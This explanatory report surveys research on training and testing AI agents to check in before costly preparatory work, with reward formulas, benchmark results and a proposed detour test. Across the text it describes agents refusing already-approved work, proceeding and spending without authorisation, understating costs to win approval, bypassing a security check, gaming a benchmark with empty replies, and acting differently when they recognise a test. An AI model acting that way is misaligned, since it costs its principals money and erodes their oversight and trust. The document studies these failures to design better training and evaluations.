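Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If eight attempts all score 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing about asking. If one of the eight instead asks first, gets no reply from the simulated manager, and ends with nothing sorted, it scores 0 and the average falls to 0.875. That attempt has an advantage of −0.875 and the others have 0.125 each, so the model becomes less likely to ask. Justified questions get no credit to offset such accidents.

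Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the general problem "compliance bias", an incentive for agents to go ahead even when they lack the information or permission they need. They trace it to three sources. In training, human raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers. Benchmarks usually score only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a database record's ID scores as well as one that looked it up. And companies track completion rates and the number of turns a task takes, and an agent that stops to ask looks worse on both.

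The evidence about benchmarks is the strongest, because anyone can inspect the scoring rules. But some benchmarks reward doing nothing rather than going ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite a finding that an agent scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by returning only empty responses. Their evidence about the effect of training comes from research on chatbots that agree too readily with users. They argue that its conclusions also apply to agents, but they didn't train any models themselves.

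Their own experiment tested seven finished models on 144 scenarios. In 120 of these, the agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or an approval. In the other 24, the user had already supplied what was needed. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped in 51% of the scenarios where it should have stopped and went ahead in 92% of those where it was free to. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% but went ahead in only 29%, often refusing work that the user had already approved.

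Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count both patterns as compliance bias, which applies the term too broadly. An incentive to finish tasks can't explain why a model won't do authorised ones. Differences in safety training might explain it, but the experiment didn't test for causes.

Telling the models to pause had mixed effects. GPT-4o stopped more often when it should have, but the share of authorised tasks it carried out fell from 79% to 4% (one scenario in 24). Software that checked each action before it ran did better. It blocked 88% to 91% of the unjustified actions and let the models complete 75% to 92% of the authorised tasks.

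Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, come closer to testing the cause. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on software and web-research tasks with vague requests, where a simulated user knew the missing details. When they rewarded only task success, the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user hardly changed, going from 43.7% to 42.5% on the software tasks and from 37.6% to 39.6% on the research tasks. Another version, trained with no penalty for burdensome questions, asked more and more of them as training went on.

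So a reward for finishing doesn't always discourage questions. In this experiment, the answers helped the agent finish and asking carried no penalty, so it had a reason to ask too many questions. The complaints agent can finish without knowing whether the job will recur, so the same kind of reward gives it no reason to ask.

### Judging a question by what happens next

Chatbots had this problem before agents did. Developers often train them on people's choices between two possible replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this training discourages questions, because raters who see only the next reply will tend to prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess.

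The researchers let the conversation continue before rating the model's possible responses. For an ambiguous query, such as one where "football" could mean two different sports, the model proposed six questions and a direct answer. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, replied to every question, and the model then answered each user. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tied, the direct answer was preferred. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring candidate in each pair.

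After training on these scores, three small models gave final answers that scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100 for how well they matched the expected ones. They scored 28.3 to 30.9 when a reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies ranked the questions instead. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor way to pick useful questions. But both methods only ranked questions against each other, so the comparison doesn't show that raters prefer answers to questions.

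When Llama 2 could either ask or answer, training raised the share of queries it asked about from 12% to 56%, but taught it much less about when to ask. Its choices agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when its answer would have been right.

For a detour, a training episode has to continue until the last batch or end with a calculation of what the later batches will cost. A couple of extra turns aren't enough, because a question about future complaints looks like a delay on Friday evening, and the $456 it might save builds up over eleven later batches.

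### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded questions directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to work alongside a customer-service agent and ask the customer questions when the agent's actions showed that something was missing. For training data, they divided simulated retail conversations into 2,676 steps and paired each step with a written statement of what the customer really wanted.

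At each step, the model proposed several questions and a simulated customer answered them. The reward measured how much more probable the answer made the customer's true goal in the model's own estimate:

reward = log-probability of the goal after the answer − log-probability before it

Both terms are averages per token. Asking nothing scores 0, and a question that distracts the model scores below 0. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means the typical probability of each token in the goal rose by about 16%.

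Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, which were not in the training data, although there were only 50 of them.

When Deng and colleagues replaced the reward with another model's rating of each question's quality, one agent did equally well on retail tasks but succeeded on 8% of airline tasks instead of 17%. Rewarding only the probability after the answer also gave worse results. This is surprising because the probability before the answer is the same for every question at a given step, so subtracting it shouldn't change how the questions compare. The result may be due to chance or to a difference in how the two versions scored the choice to ask nothing.

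Deng and colleagues also had the simulated customer give details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the whole goal in reply to any question, the model could have earned a high reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

Like a confidence threshold, this reward does not depend on what is at stake. A model trained this way might ask about the order of the categories as readily as about the classifier.

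*HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward for tasks that lack details only a human can supply. A question earned 0.3 if it asked about a missing detail and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or a repeat. At the end, the model also earned a reward equal to the fraction of missing details it had asked about. In a task with four missing details, a useful question was therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raised the expected reward whenever the question had more than about a 15% chance of being useful.

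Qwen3 32B was trained on 120 tasks in one field, either software or databases, and tested on 30 new tasks in each field. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, even though it wasn't rewarded for completing them. Training in one field also helped in the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing details. But every training task had details missing, usually three to five, so the training included no tasks in which the model should ask nothing, as it should in most of a complaints agent's jobs.

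### Making the agent respond to the cost of asking

The right number of questions also depends on the person answering them. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, included the cost of a question in the model's prompt and trained it on this reward:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

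Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and α was 0, 2 or 20. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

For each query, the researchers generated many practice conversations with different costs and different intended meanings. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the meanings, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging matters because a lucky guess scores very well in a single conversation, and training on such guesses would make the model guess more. The same problem can arise with the classifier, because training it without asking has the lowest cost of the four policies when the complaints do recur.

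On one set of questions, the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, asked in 55% of conversations when asking was free, 43% at a cost of 2, and 18% at a cost of 20. It also adjusted sensibly to costs it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the costs in its prompt but wasn't trained this way, asked more often as the cost rose, from 24% to 50%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, from 34% to 22%. Both Gemini models are old now, but a developer shouldn't assume that writing "my time costs $80 an hour" in a prompt will have the intended effect.

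Even the trained model performed better on average than on individual queries. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed the best policy for a query, the model made the right change 45% of the time on that set of questions and 62% of the time on another. Berant and colleagues supplied the costs themselves and left inferring them from a user's behaviour to future work.

Sun and colleagues instead built the user's effort into the reward. Their full method subtracted 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require work, such as reading code. It added 0.05 if every question was easy to answer and also rewarded following the user's preferences. On the software tasks, the share of low-effort sessions rose from 43.7% to 75.6%, and the task score was almost the same as with a reward for success alone. Real programmers gave the trained model an average rating of 3.75,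 compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. They thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of sessions, though some complained that the questions were generic.

A separate penalty for wrong interruptions can make a large difference. *Pulse* (2026) describes an agent trained to interrupt a task when something it remembered about the user conflicted with what it was doing. When a wrong interruption scored 0, training improved the agent's task results, but the share of its interruptions that resolved a real conflict fell from 75.1% to 68.4%. When a wrong interruption scored −1, that share rose to 81.2%, and task results improved further.

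### Remembering a limit during a long job

An agent may ask at the right moment, receive a $240 limit and then forget it hours later. OpenAI noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. In its July 2026 report on the persistent internal model, the company says that training to improve this produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (runs).

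The report gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't describe the training data. OpenAI also added new tests and a monitor before it restored access, so the later absence of serious incidents isn't good evidence for the memory training on its own.

Better memory wouldn't have prevented every failure in the report. When the model openly bypassed a security check, it clearly hadn't forgotten the restriction. But an agent could plausibly forget its budget on a long job, and developers can train against that. They could state the limit early in a run, add hours of logs and error messages, and then offer the agent something that costs more than the limit.

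### A proposed recipe for detours

None of these methods trains an agent to decide about preparation that costs the principal money. The recipe proposed below combines parts of them but has not been tested as a whole.

Each training task should include a tempting preparation, such as training a classifier or renting a faster machine. The preparation should be worthwhile in some tasks but not others, and the files should sometimes contain evidence of whether it is. Many tasks should not require the agent to ask a question. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's matched scenarios are a useful model. The manager has already approved the classifier in one version of a task but not in the other, so an agent does badly if it always asks or never asks.

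A simulated principal should answer the agent's questions during each training task. *IntentRL* (2026) first trained a model on fixed conversations, but the model asked repeated and irrelevant questions and adapted poorly to feedback. *IntentRL* then added a simulated user and penalties for this behaviour. For detours, each simulated principal should have a budget, a number of future batches and a cost of being interrupted, all hidden from the agent.

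In a similar experiment, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*) trained a model to ask questions about an image that a user wanted. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% when the simulated user answered every question. Other simulated users stopped answering after reaching a question limit that the model didn't know. Training with these impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with other impatient users, so an agent may not learn much from a hidden limit alone.

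The researchers then tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people. It produced better matches to the target images than the original model, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. The simulation hadn't predicted this drop. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped answering once they felt they had said enough.

Simulated users can also be too helpful. *LHAW* (2026) prompts its simulated user to find what is missing from the request and supply the exact information. A real manager might reply "probably" to a question about next month, or have no spending limit in mind until the bill arrives. Some simulated users should therefore answer vaguely or late, and some should approve the agent's request without reading it properly.

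The reward for each attempt would be in dollars:

reward = value of the result − money − time − interruptions − penalty for unapproved spend

Time would count mainly when the result is late. For interruptions, the trainer could use the attention cost from *Ask Less, Ask Better*. It is one unit per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and a penalty if it is of little use. When two conversations had the same number of questions, this measure matched human judgments of which took more effort 75% of the time. At $5 a unit, a question that scores 18 out of 20 for readability and 9 out of 10 for usefulness costs $6, and one that scores 8 and 3 costs $11.50.

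The last term is necessary because without it, a gamble that pays off on average can beat asking. The table assumes a 95% chance that the complaints will recur and a penalty of $1 for every dollar spent beyond the $60 that the request covers. Training without asking costs $242 on the first weekend, so the penalty is $182.

| Policy | Score for finishing | Expected cost without the penalty | Expected cost with it |
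|---|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier without asking | 1 | $262.90 | $444.90 |
| Label every batch directly | 1 | $687 | $687 |
| Ask first, then take the better route | 1 | $273.80 | $273.80 |
| Label this batch, ask in the final report | 1 | $308.90 | $308.90 |

Without the penalty, the agent comes out $10.90 ahead by not asking, so training would teach it to spend the manager's money without asking whenever it was confident enough. Unlike a fixed penalty, a per-dollar penalty grows with the size of the job, but software should still enforce the limit.

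The penalty should depend on what the principal had authorised when the agent spent the money. If the trainer penalised only spending above the hidden budget, an agent that guessed the budget correctly would receive no penalty, and it would learn to guess rather than ask.

The penalty also corrects a distortion in how many training methods, including those of Deng and Sun and their colleagues, compare attempts. These methods divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so a small win counts as much as a large one. Suppose the job has a 60% chance of recurring, the outcome is the same for every attempt in a group, and half the attempts ask while the other half go ahead. Going ahead is $20 better than asking in 60% of groups and $162 worse in the rest, so asking is $52.80 better on average. After the division, however, the $20 and $162 differences count equally, so the model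 learns to go ahead because that is better in most groups. The $182 penalty makes going ahead worse in every group. Leaving out the division, as Pranav M R and colleagues did, also solves the problem.

The penalty could also lead an agent to ask for approval to shift the blame for a bad purchase. The trainer should therefore keep subtracting the money spent even after the manager approves. If a hurried manager approves a classifier for a one-off job, the agent still does $182 worse than if it had labelled directly. Approval should also cover only the amount and purpose stated in the agent's message, so approving "this may use some more compute" would authorise nothing.

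An agent could also win approval by understating the price. If it says $150 for a $240 classifier, a manager who would have refused $240 may agree, then pay the other $90 because the work is nearly done. To discourage this, the trainer can score the top of the agent's price range, u, against the actual cost, c:

estimate penalty = 0.9 × max(c − u, 0) + 0.1 × max(u − c, 0)

This penalty is lowest on average when u is set so that the actual cost exceeds it one time in ten. For a classifier that costs $240, an upper estimate of $300 incurs a penalty of $6, and one of $150 incurs a penalty of $81. The agent gains nothing by doing unnecessary work to match a high estimate, because each extra dollar spent costs it $1 and reduces this penalty by only 10 cents.

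The agent might instead split the preparation into small purchases, so the penalty, like the spending limit, should apply to the total for the whole job. Some training tasks should also offer the preparation in instalments, because an agent that has only seen a single $240 charge may not recognise six payments of $40 as the same decision.

Before relying on an agent trained this way, a developer should show its messages to real managers and compare their answers with the simulated principals' answers. If most simulated principals approve the $240 but most real managers would refuse it, the agent will have learned to propose detours that few people want.

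## Measuring whether agents check in well

A developer who has trained an agent to check in still needs to know whether it asks at the right times. Its task completion rate doesn't show this, since all four policies for the complaints job deliver the work on time. Researchers have therefore built tests that count the agent's questions as well as its results. Most of these tests concern missing facts, such as an undefined term in a request, rather than preparation that costs the principal money.

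### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Precision is the share of an agent's check-ins that were necessary. Recall is the share of the necessary check-ins that the agent made. Suppose an agent does 200 tasks, of which 80 need a check-in. It checks in on 60 tasks, 45 of which need it. Its precision is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 and its recall is 45 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.56.

Neither figure means much alone. An agent can get perfect precision by asking once, in the most obvious case, and perfect recall by asking every time. Researchers often combine the two as

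F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives 0.64 here. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use a version called Ask-F1 that counts individual questions and missing details instead of whole tasks. If an agent uncovers four of five missing details by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision 8%. The ordinary average would be a respectable 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

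F1 penalizes needless and missed questions equally, although the two rarely cost the same. In the invented case, the 15 needless questions cost $300 at $20 each. If the agent builds a classifier for a one-off job after each of the 35 missed questions, those cost $182 each, or $6,370 in total. The table compares this agent with two that ask more often on the same 200 tasks, and counts $20 for every question, including the necessary ones.

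| Questions asked | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of questions | Cost of missed questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 | $1,200 | $6,370 | $7,570 |
| 144 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | $2,880 | $1,456 | $4,336 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The agents that ask 60 and 144 questions have the same F1, but the one that asks 60 costs its principals $3,234 more. The agent that always asks has the worst F1 and the lowest cost, though if a question costs more than $26, the agent that asks 144 becomes the cheapest. A person who receives 200 questions will also probably stop reading them carefully, which makes each one less useful. A tester should therefore publish precision and recall separately, along with an estimate of the cost in dollars.

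### Obstacles that appear during the work

HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. In each task, the researchers removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent needs. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, played by a language model, which supplies a missing detail only if the agent asks specifically about that detail. It answers any other question with "irrelevant question".

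HiL-Bench includes a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it with all the information. Many of the gaps in the information are designed to emerge during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also inspect the database. This makes HiL-Bench a reasonable model for detours that become necessary halfway through a job, as in Yang's simulation.

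The first results, from early 2026 models, were poor. Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with complete information but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, and it uncovered 14% of the missing details. On the software tasks, every model solved fewer than 10% when it had to ask.

Newer models do much better. The table gives selected scores from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in early December 2026.

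| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3% |

The margins of error are about three to six percentage points, and the top three are practically tied. The leaderboard doesn't label the score, but it is almost certainly the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, because the leading figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300 (239 for Muse Wonder). Opus 4.6 scores 38% here but averaged about 24% in the paper, so the test has apparently changed. Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer than comparisons with the paper, and the leaderboard's best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

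Asking still seems to be harder for these models than programming. According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench but 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of ordinary software work. The comparison is rough, because the model ran in different software on each test and half of HiL-Bench consists of database queries.

The leaderboard doesn't show how many needless questions the new models ask. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, and a score based on solved tasks doesn't penalise an agent for asking about everything. Ask-F1 does penalise this, but the only figures for it on the page date from spring, when the best combined score was 44%. Some of the progress may therefore come from asking more questions rather than from judging better when to ask.

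Instructions alone can produce a large part of such a gain. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested the tasks in commercial coding agents, some of whose default settings discourage questions once coding has begun. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks. When given an extra tool for asking and told it must ask or fail, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15% after similar changes, but responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

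A score therefore applies to a model together with its software and instructions, and a developer who changes any of them should test again. The complaints agent also shouldn't be told to ask or fail, because most of its jobs don't require a question before it starts.

### Tests where some questions are needless

A fair test needs some tasks in which the agent should not ask. *LHAW* removed details from long tasks, then ran agents several times on each incomplete version to see whether the missing detail mattered. It called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded without the detail. It discarded versions in which the removal left a clear but different task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". The final set has 285 versions.

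This method bases the need for a question on what happens when the agent doesn't ask it, which is better than asking a person whether a request looks vague. But success here means finishing the task, so a missing budget would usually count as benign, because the complaints get sorted whether the agent spends $60 or $242. To use the method for detours, a tester would have to classify missing details by their effect on the bill.

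The published scores are for models from late 2025. On 100 incomplete tool-use tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked at least twice as many questions. On software repairs, Sonnet asked questions in 11% of its attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. A model that seems to ask questions efficiently in one kind of work can ask too few in another.

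The researchers also varied how disruptive an interruption would seem. In 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It asked about once per attempt when the missing information was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the missing information was benign and the user was busy. Both adjustments are in the right direction, but asking the busy user fewer questions led to worse work. The gain in the agent's average partial score fell from 25.6 points to 16.7.

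*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) paired complete and shortened descriptions of 500 software problems, so an agent that always asks and one that never asks both make the right choice half the time. The table shows how three models did under different instructions. "Needless" is the share of complete descriptions that prompted a question, and "missed" is the share of shortened ones that didn't.

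| Model | Instruction | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ask if anything is unclear | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that nothing is missing | 95% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 100% |

For Sonnet 4, stronger encouragement reduced both errors, whereas Llama asked about almost everything. These models are old, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores. The study counted only questions from the first three turns, which is a weakness for present purposes. An agent that discovered the need for a detour midway and asked then would count as having missed it.

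*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) turns 750 short programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous coding tasks by leaving out the goal, leaving out a requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Over a whole conversation, GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing requirements, in an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns. The average excludes requirements the agent never asks about, so an agent that clears up one detail in the first turn and misses the rest gets a perfect 1.0. The turn count is therefore informative only alongside the share of requirements obtained. The paper's text also overstates some differences, for example describing scores of 0.867 and 0.855 as 8 to 9 percentage points apart. Every task calls for a question, as in HiL-Bench.

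An agent that lacks a fact may also keep searching when it should ask. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, using DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese research questions. Each question takes several steps to answer, and one to three of those steps are ambiguous, for instance because several people fit a description. When the instructions didn't mention ambiguity, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 81% when the researchers removed the ambiguities.

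Agents that searched and then asked got through 93% of the ambiguous steps. Those that guessed straight away got through 57%, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing got through 52%. Tao and colleagues think the 52% figure means that the agents noticed several candidates and were unsure, but failed to ask. Agents may also search longer when a step is harder, so the figures don't show that extra searching did any harm, but they do suggest it was a poor substitute for asking. A complaints agent could make the same mistake by reading through months of the manager's email for signs of a monthly job instead of asking.

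DiscoBench also measures noticing a gap separately from asking about it well. About 95% of Qwen3.6-Max's questions were well aimed, but it asked only 0.07 questions per task. With a warning about ambiguity, the models' average F1 for detecting it rose from 45% to 65%, but correct answers rose only from 29% to 34%. A developer who measures only detection could therefore overestimate how much a new instruction has helped.

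### What records of real use can show

All of these tests use tasks that researchers have altered. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead examined millions of real interactions. Some came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and others came from other companies' software that uses Claude, where it could see only single actions. For privacy reasons, Claude sorted the data into categories, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data.

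Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

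An agent's runs get longer if it stops asking needless questions, but also if it starts skipping necessary ones, so longer runs aren't necessarily a sign of better judgement.

Anthropic also compared how often Claude asked questions with how often people interrupted it in 500,000 sessions. Both became more frequent as tasks became more complex, but the questions increased faster. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of runs and experienced users about 9%, although experienced users were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step.

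When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. The categories closest to a question about the classifier are offering a choice and seeking approval. When people interrupted Claude, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those interruptions probably reflect questions the agent should have asked, or detours it shouldn't have taken, but the categories are too broad to tell which.

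Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. The logs record the questions an agent asked, so they can be used to estimate precision, but they don't show which questions it should have asked. The data also come from one company and mostly from programming. In the records of single actions, Anthropic couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and it believes several of the riskiest groups of actions were tests.

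A developer can estimate recall by reviewing a random sample of the sessions in which the agent asked nothing. In the invented case, the agent asked nothing in 140 tasks, 35 of which needed a question. A reviewer who read 40 of these sessions would expect to find about ten that needed one. But the reviewer has to know what the principal would have wanted, and for a detour this often means asking the principal.

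### A test for preparatory detours

No published test appears to measure preparatory detours specifically. The vault game in *Lomekwi* shows whether an agent builds a useful machine, but the agent has nobody to ask and spends nobody's money. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) comes closer. Its grading instructions cover work beyond the request and allow more latitude for "fix the build" than for "fix this test". Graders consider what a reasonable user would expect, whether the agent sought confirmation where it was clearly warranted, and whether it disclosed the extra work before or after doing it. Those criteria cover authority and honesty, but a test for detours must also establish whether the preparation was worthwhile.

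Such a test could give an agent the same job many times, changing one or two facts each time. The table lists such variations for the complaints job. Nobody has run the test, and the best policies follow from the figures used so far.

| What the agent finds | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Only the original request | Label the batch, ask in the final report |
| The manager calls the job a one-off | Label the batch, ask nothing |
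| Complaint files for the nine previous months | Ask first |
| The nine files, and a deadline in three hours | Label the batch, ask in the final report |
| The nine files, and a training price of $900 | Label the batch, ask nothing |
| The nine files, and approval for a classifier up to $250 | Train without asking |
| The original request, and a training price of $40 | Train without asking |

With a three-hour deadline, nine hours of training can't help with this batch. At $900, the training costs more than the $696 it would save over twelve batches. The agent should train without asking when the manager has already approved it. It should also do so when the whole classifier route costs $42, since the request already covers $60, and then offer afterwards to keep or delete the classifier. Without these two versions, an agent that has learned to ask before any preparation would look perfect.

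The full test should include other jobs, such as renting a faster machine or writing a script, so that an agent can't do well by remembering one example. The simulated managers can have the same hidden budgets, future batches and interruption costs as in the proposed training. In the original version, three-quarters of the managers would have one batch and a quarter would have twelve. The tester should work out the best policy from these proportions rather than each manager's hidden values, or the test would reward lucky guesses.

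The main score would be extra cost, the agent's average total cost minus that of the best policy. For the original request, the best policy costs $125.50. An agent that asks first costs $131, so its extra cost is $5.50. An agent that always trains costs $247.50, so its extra cost is $122.

Unapproved spending needs its own score because it can reduce the total cost, as it did when the job was 95% likely to recur. The tester should publish how often the agent exceeds its authority and the largest amount by which it does so. An average would hide rare but serious cases, since an agent that wrongly spends $240 once in 100 runs averages only $2.40 per run. Detecting rare cases also takes many runs. An agent that never overspends in 100 runs could still have a true overspending rate of about 3%.

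The test should also compare the costs an agent quotes with the actual bills. This requires letting the agent carry out some approved detours, including ones where a training run fails and has to restart. If 90% of bills are supposed to stay within the top of the agent's quoted range but 15 of 50 exceed it, managers are approving spending based on bad estimates. The tester should also record how wide the ranges are, because an agent could pass this check by always quoting a huge range.

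The last score measures how the agent responds to cues. For each pair of versions with different best policies, the tester checks whether the agent switched to the right one. Other pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the manager's name, and the agent should not switch between them. Asking first is the best policy in only one of the seven versions above. An agent that always does it may still have a modest extra cost, because a needless question costs only $20, so the dollar score alone would not show that it ignores the cues.

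### Simulated managers and models that notice a test

Simulated people who are too helpful can distort a test as well as training. The simulated human in HiL-Bench never gets tired of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be less varied and unpredictable. An agent could do well with all three and still fail with a manager who answers only half of a message.

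The detour test therefore needs the same vague, late and careless managers as the proposed training, plus some real people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers a workable format, with human participants supervising an agent whose actions are scripted. Every participant sees the same plain description of an action, including any amount of money. A tester could show managers the agent's messages in the same way and time their replies, which would replace the assumed $20 with a measured cost.

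A second problem is that the model may recognise the test. An invented company, round prices or a tool called "ask_human" could reveal it. The model might then be more careful than it would be in real work, or less careful because it assumes the money isn't real. OpenAI's rule that an agent must treat side effects as real even in an apparent test addresses the risk of less care, but a developer still has to check whether the model obeys it.

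Small changes in wording can affect how often a model asks questions. In the LHAW experiment, a short note about the user's availability halved the number of questions. Signs that its questions are being graded might similarly lead a model to ask more of them, which would inflate its measured recall.

To check whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, evaluators can build two versions of each job. The first has obvious signs of a test, and the second copies a real past job, including its untidy files and actual price list. If the agent exceeds its authority in 2% of the obvious tests and 10% of the realistic ones, the obvious tests understate the problem. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can help, but an agent may recognise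 a test without mentioning it there.

Once the agent is in use, a developer can also check billing records to compare how often it exceeds an agreed spending limit in real jobs and in the test. If the rate is much higher in real jobs, the agent may have behaved differently in the test because it recognised it as a test, or the real jobs may have included situations that encourage overspending and that the test left out. Either way, the developer should turn the jobs that went over budget into new test cases.
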